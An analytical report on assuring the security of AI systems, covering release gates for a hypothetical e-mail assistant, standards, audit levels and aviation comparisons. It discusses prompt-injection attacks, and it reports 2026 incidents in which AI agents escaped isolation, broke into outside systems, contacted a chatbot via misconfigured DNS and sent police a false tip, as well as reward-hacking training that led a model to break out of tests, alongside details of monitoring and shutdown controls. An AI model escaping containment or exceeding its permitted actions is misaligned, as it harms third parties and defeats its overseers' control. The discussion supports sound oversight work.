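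BSIMM16 was also the first edition to leave the framework's structure unchanged, which Black Duck takes as a sign that software security has matured. Another possible reason is that a survey of common practice can't include new activities until enough firms have adopted them. Most of the AI-related changes that Black Duck highlights concern code written by AI. For example, 12% more organisations use risk rankings to decide where they can safely deploy such code. A firm could do this well without ever testing a product against prompt injection.

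### Venables's five control areas

The five areas of control that Venables recommends are aimed at AI more directly.

1. **Software lifecycle.** The supplier protects the integrity of its code and everything it gets from others, including how the parts fit together.
2. **Data governance.** It keeps track of training data, fine-tuning data (used to adapt a finished model), test data and the model's weights. Few organisations do this well, in Venables's view.
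3. **Operational risk.** It surrounds the model with guardrails and circuit breakers, which apply fixed rules to a component whose behaviour varies. A limit on how many messages the assistant can send in an hour would be one.
4. **Identity and access.** It decides what each agent and application may do, and under whose identity. An assistant that acts for one employee should not be able to open another's mailbox.
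5. **Testing and validation.** It tests continuously. Developers of ordinary software test mainly when they change something, but an AI system's behaviour can drift between changes.

Four of the five areas would be familiar to a security team that had never seen a language model. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, similarly told a US congressional subcommittee in June, in *The AI Security Landscape*, that new AI capabilities don't demand new security practices, and that existing ones such as access controls, security reviews and monitoring still apply. But he also said that the model and the software built directly around it fail in unpredictable ways that traditional methods were not designed to handle. Fixed rules work better on the environment the agent runs in and on its access to tools.

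### The e-mail assistant at four gates

A release gate is a checkpoint that a system may not pass until somebody has reviewed and accepted specified evidence. Suppose the first supplier builds its e-mail assistant around a model licensed from a large developer, and sets up four gates.

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | What stops the release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | System diagram, threat models, ranked risks | Head of security | A route for private data to leave that no rule outside the model controls | Risk list, with a named owner for each accepted risk |
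| Data and model intake | Origin and version of each component, developer's test results, access tests on the search | Data owner and a security engineer | A component of unknown origin, or a search that returns files the user may not open | Inventory entry for each component |
| Pre-release | Red-team report, replays of old attacks, results of a shutdown drill | An executive who does not answer for the launch date | A contract leaving in any test, an agreed limit exceeded, or a failed drill | Results for the exact version tested, and signed exceptions |
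| Change after release | Description of the change, repeated tests, recent alerts | Product owner for small changes, head of security for new models or tools | A worse result than the agreed limit allows, or a new way out for data | Change log, and a working copy of the previous version |

The assistant fails the first gate because its original design lets one agent access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Meserole told the subcommittee about this "lethal trifecta" and suggested not giving any single agent all three abilities for riskier uses. The supplier changes the design so that an employee must press a button to send anything outside the company, and the display program never opens links by itself. This makes the assistant less useful, since it can no longer answer a customer overnight, but the change takes little work because nobody has written the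 code yet.

At the second gate, the supplier has to accept a model that it can't inspect properly. If it downloads the model, it can compare a checksum (a short code computed from the file) with the one the developer published to confirm that nobody altered the file in transit. If the model runs on the developer's servers, there is no file to check, and the supplier needs a contract that requires the developer to give notice before changing anything. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor planted by the developer, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that there may be no efficient way to find one by inspection. The gate is useful because it establishes who is responsible for the model, but it doesn't establish that the model is sound.

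The search is easier to check. A tester logs in as a junior employee, queries the search directly for salary files, and sees whether it returns any. If it does, the assistant's release is delayed until an engineer corrects the permissions.

The hardest decision comes at the third gate. Say the red team could not extract any contracts, but forged e-mails still make the assistant omit a deadline from its summary in 4% of attempts. A rule requiring a 0% success rate for attacks would keep every such assistant off the market. The executive can accept the 4%, require each summary to link to the original messages, and have the exception expire after six months so that somebody has to review it. The record then shows who accepted the risk and why, and a customer could ask to see it.

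Three months after release, the model's developer brings out a new version. The product looks the same, but the red team's findings applied to the old model. The supplier reruns its saved attacks on the new model and compares the results before it switches. If the new model does worse, the supplier keeps the old one for as long as the developer keeps it available. Adding a calendar tool would send the assistant back to the design gate, because the tool might create another way for data to leak.

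These gates will slow the supplier down, and the delay grows with the number of changes. Venables thinks human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of code AI now produces. He would reserve them for the most critical code, such as the part of a bank's system that signs huge payments, and have agents check the rest, as long as those agents are sufficiently independent of the ones that wrote it. A supplier could sort its changes the same way, but it would then depend on the sorting rule, since an attacker would benefit most from a dangerous change that looked routine.

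### Standards and legal duties

Several standards and laws already describe parts of such a process. In the table, a high-risk system is one the EU AI Act puts in a special class because of its use, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems, in 13 principles from design to end of life | European standard, published around the start of 2026; voluntary |
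| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI models, as an addition to NIST's general software guidance | Final since July 2024; voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft issued in December 2025; voluntary |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including agents | Issued in stages, starting with a concept paper in August 2025; voluntary |
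| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Published in December 2023; voluntary, with certification available |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Binding law; original start date 2 August 2026, postponement proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | A quality management system for providers of high-risk systems | As for Article 15 |

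The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. The latest start date would be December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. An assistant that summarises office mail would normally fall outside the high-risk class, but it could fall inside if the firm used it to rank job applicants. The voluntary standards matter more for most buyers of such assistants, because a buyer can write them into a contract.

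The documents also differ in scope. SP 800-218A covers the development of models and their integration into other software, but not the operation of the finished system, so a supplier that followed it fully could still have no plan for a leak. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management of AI in general, including security. The ETSI standard comes closest to the supplier's four gates, because it covers a system's whole life and assigns duties to developers, operators and those who look after the data.

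Article 17 requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development, for managing data, for reporting serious incidents, and for making staff accountable. Article 15 covers the product itself. It requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and names attacks that a system must withstand where relevant, such as poisoned training data. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement. European lawmakers therefore asked for measurement alongside processes, rather than treating processes as a replacement for it.

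Developers of the largest models have separate duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A supplier that licenses a model can read such documents at its intake gate. None of the standards or articles in the table sets a maximum attack success rate, so each company has to choose its own limits.

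### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes gates at a model developer. OpenAI tightened them after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to release, and a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

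During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave as intended. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Once staff can use a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of real programming work to see what the model tends to do. Public release requires more tests, including automated attacks, and outside testers examine the most capable models. An internal safety group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may review the decision at each stage.

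OpenAI can also stop a model between gates. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The infrastructure that runs the models carries out the halt, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permission checks, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

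An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much of the response such a system can speed up. An agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Staff spent nearly all of that time deciding what to do, so a faster switch would have saved very little. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so the response to this kind of incident no longer waits for a person to decide.

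OpenAI has also withheld a model at a release gate. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Giving up a release is better evidence of a company's commitment to its process than a written policy, but it doesn't show that the bar was set at the right level.

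These reviews deal mainly with the risk that a model will misbehave or help a criminal. They can't establish that an e-mail assistant built on the model will keep a customer's contracts private. OpenAI doesn't control the assistant's search, display program or permissions, so the assistant's supplier still needs its own release gates.

### The case for relying on process

A process can cover parts of a system that no test examines. A red team that spends two weeks attacking the assistant won't find out whether the supplier cancels the passwords of programmers who leave, or whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends. An assessor can ask about both. The answers matter because an attacker with a former programmer's password can edit the approved list without sending the assistant any mail.

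A process also still works when the model changes. The attack success rate of last year's model is of little use to a firm running this year's, but the change gate works the same way for both. This gives processes an advantage on durability, one of the five requirements for a meter, although the supplier has to repeat the procedure for each new model to get a current answer.

An engineer who has to sign an exception is answerable for it, so she has a reason to read the report first. This works only if she can refuse without damaging her career. If the head of sales can overrule her in private, signing only makes her the person blamed for a decision she couldn't stop.

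The best argument for process is that it can respond to attacks nobody foresaw. A test contains the attacks its designers thought of, and a proof covers only attacks within its assumptions. Monitoring can pick up the consequences of an unknown attack, such as an assistant sending ten times its usual amount of data, and the supplier can switch the assistant off before anyone understands the cause. On 20 September, OpenAI noticed that an agent was talking to an outside chatbot, and it did not need to have predicted the DNS trick to do so. This argument is weaker for small thefts, since one contract sent out in an ordinary-looking message may never set off an alert.

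All four arguments are reasons to expect a good process to help, but only evidence about results can show whether organisations that follow one end up with more secure systems.

### Where the thresholds come from

Release gates need thresholds, and the supplier can check many of these only by measuring something. Meserole himself told the subcommittee that effective risk management depends on effective measurement. Anyone who relies on processes because security tests are unreliable will therefore still depend on those tests at the release gate.

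Dehghantanha's survey gives an example of a numerical gate based on the unsafe action rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which the agent does something its policy forbids. The tests run automatically whenever developers change the system, and the change fails if the rate rises by more than two percentage points on any attack path. The survey distinguishes eight such paths, including hostile content, tools, stored memory and the supply chain, and mentions 100 trials on each as a possible amount of testing.

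With 100 trials, the rule would mostly respond to chance. Suppose an agent's true unsafe action rate is 5% on every path, and a change to its software makes no difference at all. The supplier runs 100 independent trials before the change and 100 after it. On any one path, the measured rate will rise by more than two points about 21% of the time. With eight paths, the chance that at least one of them does so is

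1 − (1 − 0.21)⁸ ≈ 0.85

The harmless change would therefore fail the gate about five times out of six. The gate would also miss a real increase from 5% to 10% in the true rate on one path about a quarter of the time. To keep false alarms on a single path down to 5%, the supplier would need roughly 640 trials before each change and 640 after it. Keeping them to 5% across all eight paths would take about 1,500 per path each time. The supplier would need fewer trials if the same scenarios failed every time, since chance would then play a smaller part. Dehghantanha recommends publishing confidence intervals and checking in advance whether a test is large enough, but a supplier that copied only the two-point rule would lose that protection.

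The rule has other problems that more trials would not fix. Ten successive changes could each add 1.9 points and pass, leaving the agent 19 points worse than at the start. The supplier can prevent this by comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version. The rule also allows a rise from 0.1% to 2%, which means about twenty times as many unsafe actions, and it does not test whether the first version was good enough.

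Some companies define their thresholds in words instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had for the first time met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Wording a threshold this way avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as well protected, probably using test results.

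A gate needs only enough evidence for one decision. The executive at the third gate has to know whether this assistant, with these permissions, is good enough for these customers until the next review. A security meter, by contrast, would have to rank all systems on one scale, for every buyer, and keep doing so as attackers improve.

Suppose an assistant would save the firm $200,000 a year and each leaked contract would cost it $2 million. On money alone, the firm should use the assistant if it expects fewer than 0.1 leaks a year, or one in ten years. If the evidence puts the figure between 0.001 and 0.01, the firm can go ahead despite the tenfold uncertainty. If the range is 0.02 to 0.5, the firm can't decide on that evidence. It could pay for more tests, or it could avoid the need for them by keeping the most valuable contracts out of the assistant's reach. If that reduced the cost of a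 leak to $200,000, the firm could tolerate up to one leak a year, which is more than the evidence predicts.

This reply seems right, but it works only if the firm can trust the range. An attacker with a new technique can push the true figure far above it, much as a newer model suddenly made the AI Security Institute's simulated network easy to break. A gate decision should therefore expire after a set time, and sooner if attackers' tools improve sharply. The reply also contradicts the Berryville Institute's claim that benchmarks don't work, if that claim is taken literally, because a gate that relied on worthless tests would be worthless too. It is consistent with the weaker claim that a score is useful only to someone who knows how the test works.

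Suppliers can rely less on thresholds by checking more conditions at the design gate, where many have a yes-or-no answer. An engineer doesn't need to estimate a rate to check whether the display program opens links automatically. Suppliers will still need a threshold for missing deadlines, which affect 4% of summaries, and someone willing to sign off on that threshold.

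## Whether good processes produce secure systems

Release gates are worthwhile if suppliers that use them produce assistants that leak less. The gates' records can't show this, because a supplier can complete every form and still sell a product that sends contracts to unauthorised people. People who trust processes often cite aviation, where regulators have long accepted software largely because of how its developers built it.

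### A failure rate nobody can test

Under the usual reading of the rules for airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose engineers try to confirm this by running the flight-control software and waiting. For 95% confidence, the rule of three, with hours in place of attempts, requires a failure-free run of

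*T* ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years, and the count would start again after every repair.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove bugs. These models still need far too much testing to reach such a rate. The second is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may make mistakes on the same hard cases, and nobody can confirm independence at such low rates by experiment.

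In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a program's record of running without failure predicts its future reliability. If engineers know only that a program has run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is about *T*/(*T* + *t*). Ten years without failure therefore give only an even chance of another ten. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

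Regulators therefore rely mainly on DO-178C, a standard for developing the software. It has five levels, and the one that applies depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in a decision, with proof that each can change the outcome by itself |
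| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, with discomfort or injuries | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

One objective is that developers can trace the code back to written requirements. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives.

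Level A does not come with a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development work because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

A buyer can therefore conclude from a Level A label that the developers met 71 objectives, but not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

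### McDermid's objection and aviation's record

In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked for evidence that risk varies with the levels in such standards. Developers do more work at the higher levels, so software built to those levels ought to fail less often. If nobody has shown that it does, some of the extra work may achieve nothing. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly note in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers nevertheless argue that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard.

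McDermid wanted more evidence about the product itself. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a 2009 review article, argues that such direct evidence is more credible because it doesn't depend on whether the developers' practices work. The proof that an e-mail assistant writes only to approved addresses is an example.

Product evidence has limits too. British safety law expects companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. To apply that rule, a company has to know how much risk the next step would remove. McDermid concluded that neither process evidence nor product evidence readily shows this for software.

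Airliners have flown for decades on software built to DO-178C and its predecessors, and investigators have traced very few deaths, if any, to code that failed to meet its requirements. The process probably contributed to that record, but its effect can't be separated from that of backup computers, trained pilots and independent investigators who study every crash. The record also can't confirm that the software meets the required failure rate. If one version of a program flew 300 million hours without a catastrophic failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 10⁻⁸ an hour, ten times the required rate.

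The requirements can also be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor on each plane. The software did what its designers had specified, so checking the code against the specification could not have revealed that the specification was dangerous.

The comparison with AI security is weaker still, because aviation's safety record comes mostly from flights where nobody was attacking the software. Backup computers help because they seldom fail at the same time, but a hostile e-mail that fools one copy of an AI assistant will probably fool the others.

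The coverage rules also mean little for a language model. The program that runs the model is a fairly short series of arithmetic operations, and a single harmless e-mail may exercise nearly all of it. A tester could report almost complete coverage and know nothing about how the model responds to a hostile message. OpenAI wants developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run, but its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation is hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

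### Results in ordinary computer security

Computer security fails far more often than aviation, so researchers have failures to count. But much of the best-known evidence doesn't compare like with like.

Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory in 2004. The process adds threat modelling, code analysis and a final security review to the development of each product. Microsoft counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows XP in the year after its release, and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, which had gone through the process. For the database program SQL Server, its count over three years fell from 34 for the 2000 version to 3 for the 2005 version.

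These comparisons involve different programs in different years. Customers were slow to adopt Vista, which may have given researchers less reason to examine it, and the Slammer worm of 2003 drew unusual attention to the older SQL Server. On the other hand, more people were looking for flaws by 2007 than in 2002, which should have made Vista look worse. A fall from 34 to 3 is too large to dismiss, but the figures can't show how much of it the process caused. They also count disclosed flaws rather than break-ins.

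Insurance claims are closer to what a buyer cares about. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, restricted access and protection against malware. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But firms choose whether to apply. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year and careless ones make 12.5, with or without a certificate. If only the careful firms applied, certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even though the certificate had changed nothing. Real firms don't divide so neatly, so the controls probably explain some of the difference. A better study would match certified firms with uncertified ones of the same size and trade, or follow the same firms before and after certification.

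Some studies of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, measure outcomes other than security. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) examined how certification affected firms' financial performance, which can't show whether certified firms suffered fewer breaches.

Researchers have made closer comparisons for individual controls. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts with signs of suspicious activity. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2% overall and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The second figure is especially useful because those accounts were already exposed. Users with multi-factor authentication may still have been more careful in other ways.

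Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed US hospitals over several years and found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was more effective in hospitals that had made it part of their daily work than in those that had adopted it largely for show. A survey that recorded only whether a hospital had the technology would not show this difference.

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when careful people choose the careful option. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a US health-care organisation received ten rounds of fake phishing e-mails. Employees randomly assigned to receive training if they fell for one did less than two percentage points better than those who got no training. The researchers also found no significant link between having recently completed the annual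 security course and resisting the e-mails.

An assessor might give a company one tick for staff training and one for multi-factor authentication, although the evidence for their effects is very different. A list of activities therefore can't show whether a company's processes are good unless someone has measured which activities work.

### The missing study for AI

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares breaches of AI systems at similar organisations with and without a particular security process. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of e-mail assistants suffer a serious leak each year and release gates halve that figure. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 assistants with gates and 2,300 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to look for leaks themselves, because a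 supplier with good monitoring will report incidents that a careless one never notices.

Anthropic has tested one part of its own process. Developers train models partly on practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a badly built task can reward a model for cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic checks its tasks and removes or repairs the faulty ones. To find out what these checks prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that its monitors or reviewers had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

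The experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so it is good evidence that training on faulty tasks can cause harm. It doesn't show how much harm the checks prevent in practice, because a developer that skipped them would train on a mixture of sound and faulty tasks, whereas the experiment used a set chosen for its faults. When Anthropic reviewed its tasks in April, it flagged just over 10% of them. The experiment also measured the model's behaviour rather than how well a product resists attacks by outsiders.

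### Failures at two laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic had failures in 2026 despite having money, security staff and strong reasons to avoid a scandal. These cases mostly involve models that acted beyond their instructions, but security teams also use the processes that failed, isolation and monitoring, against human attackers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in supposedly separate environments, were involved in unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI already had isolation and monitoring in place, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had focused its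 monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and restored each type of work only after checking it. It strengthened the isolation and extended the monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

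The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had no adequate procedure for checking that the environment was sealed, and generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had finished.

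That spring Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had paused most new product features, but the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. An assessor who counted security activities would probably have scored Anthropic higher in June than in March, even though this gap remained.

Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete, as it scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found those transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, and that they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

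Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. These are sensible changes that required no new discovery.

A month later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about less serious cases on real websites. In one, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of known attacks, includes only what its writer thought of. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing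 would have prohibited sending the tip.

The reporting process was slow too. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. The police still criticised the company for the delay, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts at two months. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

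### Whether the failures count against processes

A critic can argue that two of the world's best-funded AI companies had processes and that the processes failed. A defender can answer that the companies found, reported and fixed the faults, as a good process should. If people blame every failure on a bad process and credit every repair to a good one, no incident can count as evidence against processes. Herley's complaint about security advice applies here, and so does his remedy of stating in advance what should happen if a security measure works.

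The process that OpenAI introduced in August improved detection, but not yet the response. Under its new rule, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitors raised the alarm much faster than in July, when unsanctioned activity went on for days. But staff took roughly five times as long to stop the job as the rule allowed, assuming that the alert had the highest priority. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown also failed.

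OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. It has since introduced automatic stops, and the next real alert can show whether they work.

The cases show that a well-funded process does not reliably prevent failures. Processes may still help companies to recover and improve, and the faster detection in September supports this. The cases can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are more or less secure than other developers, because a company that has disclosed nothing may have found nothing, or may not have looked.

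They also show how much the companies depended on outsiders to find their faults. Anthropic began its search because of a rival's disclosure, and found the January incident because METR needed records. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR would like investigators to be able to remove parts of a model's training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Aviation learns much from crash investigators who don't work for the airline or the manufacturer, whereas AI companies still largely choose who investigates them and what those people may see.

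The firm can apply the same test to its two suppliers on a smaller scale. It can ask when each supplier's last incident began, when somebody noticed, when it ended, and whether the supplier or a customer found it. A supplier that noticed a leak within an hour and stopped it within two has given the firm some evidence that its monitoring works. If a supplier says it has never had an incident, the firm should ask to see the results of its last drill.

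## Audits, certificates and safety cases

If a supplier hands over the results of its last drill, the firm has only the supplier's word that the drill took place and that the figures are right. An auditor can check both once on behalf of every customer, which costs much less than each customer sending its own experts. But audits differ a good deal in what they check.

### Documents, controls and attacks

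An e-mail assistant might have a list of approved addresses, with a rule that two managers must approve each new one. An auditor checking documents asks to see the written rule. An auditor checking controls picks some of last year's changes to the list and asks to see the approvals. Someone testing resistance logs in as an ordinary programmer and tries to add an address without approval.

A supplier can pass an audit of its documents even if nobody follows the rules in them. An audit of controls is harder to pass, and business customers most often receive this kind, usually as a SOC 2 report. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, explains that licensed independent accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, writes the criteria. A Type 1 report covers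 the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose staff changed the list 400 times last year and the auditor examines 25 of the changes. If 20 of the 400 had no approval, the auditor has a 73% chance of catching at least one, so sampling detects sloppiness fairly well. But a thief needs to add only one address, and the auditor has a 6% chance of picking that change. The supplier could fix this cheaply by having a program compare all 400 changes with the approvals.

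Even a control that works every time may not stop an attack. All 400 changes could have the required approval even though any programmer can edit the list directly in the database. Someone testing the system's resistance to attack might discover this in an afternoon, but an auditor checking its controls would report that the rule was working.

### Seven levels that look like a meter

Governments have certified the security of commercial products for decades. Their main scheme, Common Criteria, is an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and similar national schemes in the 1990s. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the protections it offers. The vendor can base this on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A licensed laboratory then checks that the product meets the target, and a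 government body issues the certificate.

Each certificate has an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the product's functions match their description. At EAL4, they also study the detailed design and a sample of the source code, and look for weaknesses that an attacker with modest skills could exploit. EAL7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design. The levels grade the depth of the evaluation, though a buyer could easily mistake them for measurements of security. A product can reach a high level against a target that leaves out the attacks the buyer fears.

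Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4, and according to *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) it promoted the certificate heavily. The best-known critic was Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who wrote *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Microsoft had chosen a protection profile that assumes well-managed, non-hostile users and covers only accidental or casual attempts to break in. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page, summarises the profile as "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email", but most customers had bought Windows to use the internet and email.

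Evaluators at EAL4 do look at some code and try some attacks, so the course page also goes too far when it says the rating proves "a lot of paperwork" and reveals nothing about the software's quality. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blogger's reply to Shapiro's essay, objects that people often misunderstand and overstate what an EAL means. The objection is fair to the scheme, but it supports the critics' main point, because a grade that buyers regularly misread does little to help them choose products.

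Shapiro also thought that the scheme's supporters encouraged the misreading. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Shapiro (2002) described a kind of "grade inflation", in which the people behind Common Criteria modestly exaggerated how effective each level was because they worried that assurance would seem impossibly difficult. Adam Shostack replied that businesses considered EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that businesses thought so, but said they were wrong because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

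Windows Vista shows even more clearly that the level describes how thorough the evaluation was. Vista and Windows Server 2008 received an EAL1 certificate through an Australian scheme while an American evaluation at EAL4+ was still under way, as Microsoft confirmed to customers who asked. The same two products received the EAL4+ certificate in September 2009, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. The level rose because a second group of evaluators had examined the products more thoroughly, not because the products had become three levels more secure.

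The first supplier could do the same with its e-mail assistant. It could write a security target that covers passwords and encrypted storage but omits prompt injection, then advertise whatever level it achieved.

### Levels for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a company with a well-tested product may still use a riskier model internally. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, social harms such as addiction, and information security, including theft of users' data.

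The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each requires more time and access than the one below it, and allows the auditor to draw firmer conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; staff who ignore the written rules |
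| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, test logs, partial access to the model's workings, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release gate for this model | Problems outside the sample; deliberate fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | The company has made no hidden training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
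| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

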